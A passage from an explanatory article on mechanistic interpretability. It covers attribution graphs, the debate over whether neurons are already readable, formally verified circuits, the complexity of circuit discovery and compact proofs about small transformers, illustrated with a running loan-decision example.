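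3. Keep the attention layers' choice of which tokens to draw on fixed. Each internal feature's input is then a weighted sum, and the contribution of one feature to another is its activity times the weight of the connections between them.
4. Draw the contributions as arrows and remove the weak ones.

Suppose an internal feature that favours approval receives a total of 2.0 for A's application: 1.2 from a feature for steady jobs, 0.5 from one for guarantors and 0.3 from error terms. The analyst can interpret the first two contributions, but the error terms, 15% of the total, come from parts of the computation that the replacement failed to capture. Like a gradient, the graph describes how the model behaved on one input, so it doesn't show whether the guarantor would have been enough without the job.

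With the error terms, the replacement matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but only because the analyst has added whatever was missing. Without them, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues reported that they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the computation.

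Experiments on the original model can provide further evidence. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph for this prompt includes internal features for Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity of these features with that of features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step on this prompt, but it doesn't prove that the graph is complete or that the model takes the same step on other prompts.

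The replacement model may also compute the same output differently from the original, and the graph doesn't explain why attention moved information between particular tokens, because the method keeps attention patterns fixed. Given such doubts, Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* sensibly tests the method on a mechanism researchers already know. They have no correct answer to compare against when the mechanism is unfamiliar.

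Internal features can be harder to interpret than their labels suggest. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams got different results when they mapped the same model. A feature labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely religious text, or even to text with no logical connection to religion. Programs similar to those the teams used can also find seemingly meaningful features in networks with random weights, so a convincing label is weak evidence that the model learned the concept in training.

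### Whether neurons are already readable

Researchers wouldn't need a replacement if they could interpret the model's own neurons. The main reason to think they can't is the *superposition hypothesis*, under which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by spreading them over shared neurons. A neuron could then respond to both cats and cars because the two rarely occur together.

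On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped to establish the view by co-writing a 2020 paper, which used a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 as an example of one that responds to unrelated concepts, in this case cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and the corners of pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

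Cammarata argues that most neurons with several meanings developed through what he calls *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out to related ones. One neuron in a language model responds to "iy", to "diy" and to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to a mix of words starting with "pr", Bengali text and random-looking strings, but when he translated the Bengali and decoded the strings, he found more "pr" words.

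His evidence for LLMs comes from neurons in two models. In 2023, he and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he has now examined a random sample of 500 with modern AI tools and thinks about 70% have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity separately, as "neuron poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained.

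A random sample of 500 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so sampling error can't explain the increase from 1.7% to 70%. Deciding what counts as one meaning is harder. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he also thinks that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything*, a detailed review of the essay and the reactions to it, that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

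People can easily invent a common theme for examples they have already seen, so a better test is whether the theme predicts what else a neuron will respond to. The V-shape explanation does fairly well on this test because it fits fox faces and flames as well as cats and cars. Testing thousands of neurons this way, with the predictions written down in advance, would be much more convincing than estimating how many have one main function. Cammarata calls the audit preliminary and has promised a technical companion paper. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common element.

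Superposition in LLMs also remains a hypothesis, not an established fact, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). A neuron can respond to several unrelated things even when the network has room to keep them apart, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nobody has measured how much each possible cause contributes to this in a trained model. Cammarata could therefore be right that researchers have overestimated superposition but wrong that it hardly matters.

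Even perfectly readable neurons would not explain a decision by themselves. The small loan network has a unit that is on exactly when an applicant has a guarantor and no debt. The unit is easy to name, but to find out whether A needs it, the analyst also has to know how the network combines it with income. Nanda similarly points out that in an LLM, a neuron for pointed objects may look harmless and still have a dangerous role in combination with another neuron.

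### Circuits that hold for every nearby input

The next step is to find which parts of a network work together. A *circuit* is a part of the network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour by itself. To test it, researchers use *patching*: they fix everything outside the circuit at constant values and check whether the output stays about the same.

The loan network, 1 − ReLU(1 − income − ReLU(guarantor − debt)), shows why a few tests can mislead. If the analyst sets the inner unit to zero, the rest of the network becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − income), which approves anyone with an income. This circuit gives the same output as the whole network for A and B, and for everyone with an income, but it refuses an applicant with a guarantor, no debt and no income, whom the whole network approves. The choice of constant also matters. If she sets the inner unit to its average, 0.25, the output for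 applicant C becomes 0.25 instead of 0.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a neural network verifier to find circuits without such exceptions near a set of images. For every input z within a chosen perturbation radius of those images, they require

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

where f_G(z) is the whole network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's and δ is the largest difference they allow. To check this, they join the network and the circuit into one larger network with shared inputs and have the verifier bound the difference between the two outputs, using techniques such as bound propagation.

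Their program starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the property. They compared it with a version that tested each removal only on sampled inputs. The networks were image models from the literature on verification, and the components were single neurons for the digits and convolutional filters (small pattern detectors) for the others. Each method produced circuits for 100 batches of images per dataset:

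| Dataset | Sampling: mean size | Sampling: robust | Sampling: mean time | Proof: mean size | Proof: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet (taxiway images) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

All the proved circuits were robust, as their proofs guaranteed. They were only slightly larger than the sampled ones but took much longer to find. Almost half of the sampled circuits for CIFAR-10 also passed the robustness test, so Hadad and colleagues overstate their results when they write that even infinitesimal changes break the sampled circuits.

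In another test, they let the components outside the circuit take any values they could have on nearby images, instead of fixing them at constants. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with constant values passed this check. A circuit that fails may depend on the particular constants, so it is weak evidence of how the unmodified network works.

### Finding the smallest circuit

Researchers usually want a small circuit, because it is easier to understand. But the deletion algorithm works less well on circuits than on sufficient reasons. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two yes/no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six units. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of units are on:

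- unit 1 is on when x₂ is 1
- units 2 and 3 are on when x₁ is 1
- units 4 and 5 are on when exactly one of the inputs is 1
- unit 6 is always off

Units 2 and 3 cancel out, as do 4 and 5, so the network always outputs x₂. Unit 1 alone would do the same. The circuit with units 1, 2 and 3 also works, but removing any one of them breaks it. A program that drops one unit at a time can therefore stop at three units when unit 1 alone is enough. This can't happen with sufficient reasons, because fixing another answer never weakens the guarantee.

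Hadad and colleagues show how to restore this property for circuits. Broadly, the proof has to hold for all the values the removed components could take, and any mixture of those values, rather than just one set of constants. Adding a component then never breaks a working circuit, and the deletion algorithm finds a working circuit with no superfluous components. They also prove a counterpart to the relationship between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations, which is that a smallest circuit is a smallest set of components that includes at least one member of every set whose removal would make a working circuit impossible.

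Finding that smallest circuit is still hard. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies many versions of the search in multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler than transformers. It proves that many of them are intractable in the worst case, and that some are intractable even if an approximate answer is enough.

They also found easier goals. A *quasi-minimal* circuit only has to contain at least one component it can't do without. To find one, a program can put the components in order and use binary search to find a point where removing one more breaks the circuit. With a million components, this takes about 20 checks. However, the circuit may contain many components it doesn't need, and each check may be hard if it requires a proof.

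### Compact proofs about tiny transformers

A circuit can also help to prove something about the whole model. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layers that had learned to find the largest number in a short list. They tried to prove a lower limit on the model's accuracy over all possible lists, and tested their proofs on models trained with 151 random seeds.

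For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, one proof is to run the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists. This gives the model's exact accuracy but doesn't show how it works. A shorter proof can use the fact that the model attends most to the largest number in the list and then copies what it attends to. For each possible largest number, we can work out which smaller numbers would draw the most attention away from it. If the model still gives the right answer with those numbers, it also does so for all lists where the smaller numbers draw less attention.

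Gross and colleagues created 102 variations of proofs that set limits on a model's accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding led to tighter limits. Such proofs are therefore an unusually strict test of an account of a model's internals, because a mistaken account will not support a short proof of a tight limit.

The main difficulty was what the researchers call "compounding structureless errors". A simple account of a mechanism leaves many small discrepancies with no pattern. Suppose there are 100, each adding or subtracting 0.01 from a score. They will mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of around 0.1. But unless each one is examined separately, a proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of 1.0. In a model with many layers, such allowances can grow until the proof shows nothing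 useful.

### What can be proved about transformers now

These models had fewer than 10,000 parameters, and finding the largest number is an unusually clear task. Other researchers have adapted verifiers to larger transformers, although attention makes this difficult because it multiplies quantities that all depend on the input. Bonaert and colleagues' DeepT, from 2021, handled networks of up to 12 layers that classified short texts as positive or negative. It could prove that the answer stayed the same when any of the words changed to a listed synonym. This guarantee is useful, but the networks were far smaller than the models in Young's experiment, most of which have between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters. No one appears to have proved a comparable property of an LLM of that size, and Hadad and colleagues accept that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

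The bank can still prove something about an LLM if it restricts the inputs enough. If it accepts only yes/no answers to the original three questions and inserts them into a fixed prompt, there are eight possible prompts. If the LLM always picks the most likely token and its software gives the same result every time, the bank can run all eight and derive every sufficient reason from the table of decisions. With 20 questions it would need about a million runs, which would be expensive but possible. The proof would no longer apply if the prompt's wording changed.

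The bank could also use the LLM only to read the application. Young mentions a method called Faithful CoT, in which a model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it. Similarly, an LLM could turn A's letter into three yes/no answers and leave the decision to the loan rule. The bank could then prove which of those answers were sufficient for the decision, but not that the LLM had read the letter correctly. If A wrote that her father used to be her guarantor and the LLM recorded "yes", the proof would rely on a guarantor she no longer has.
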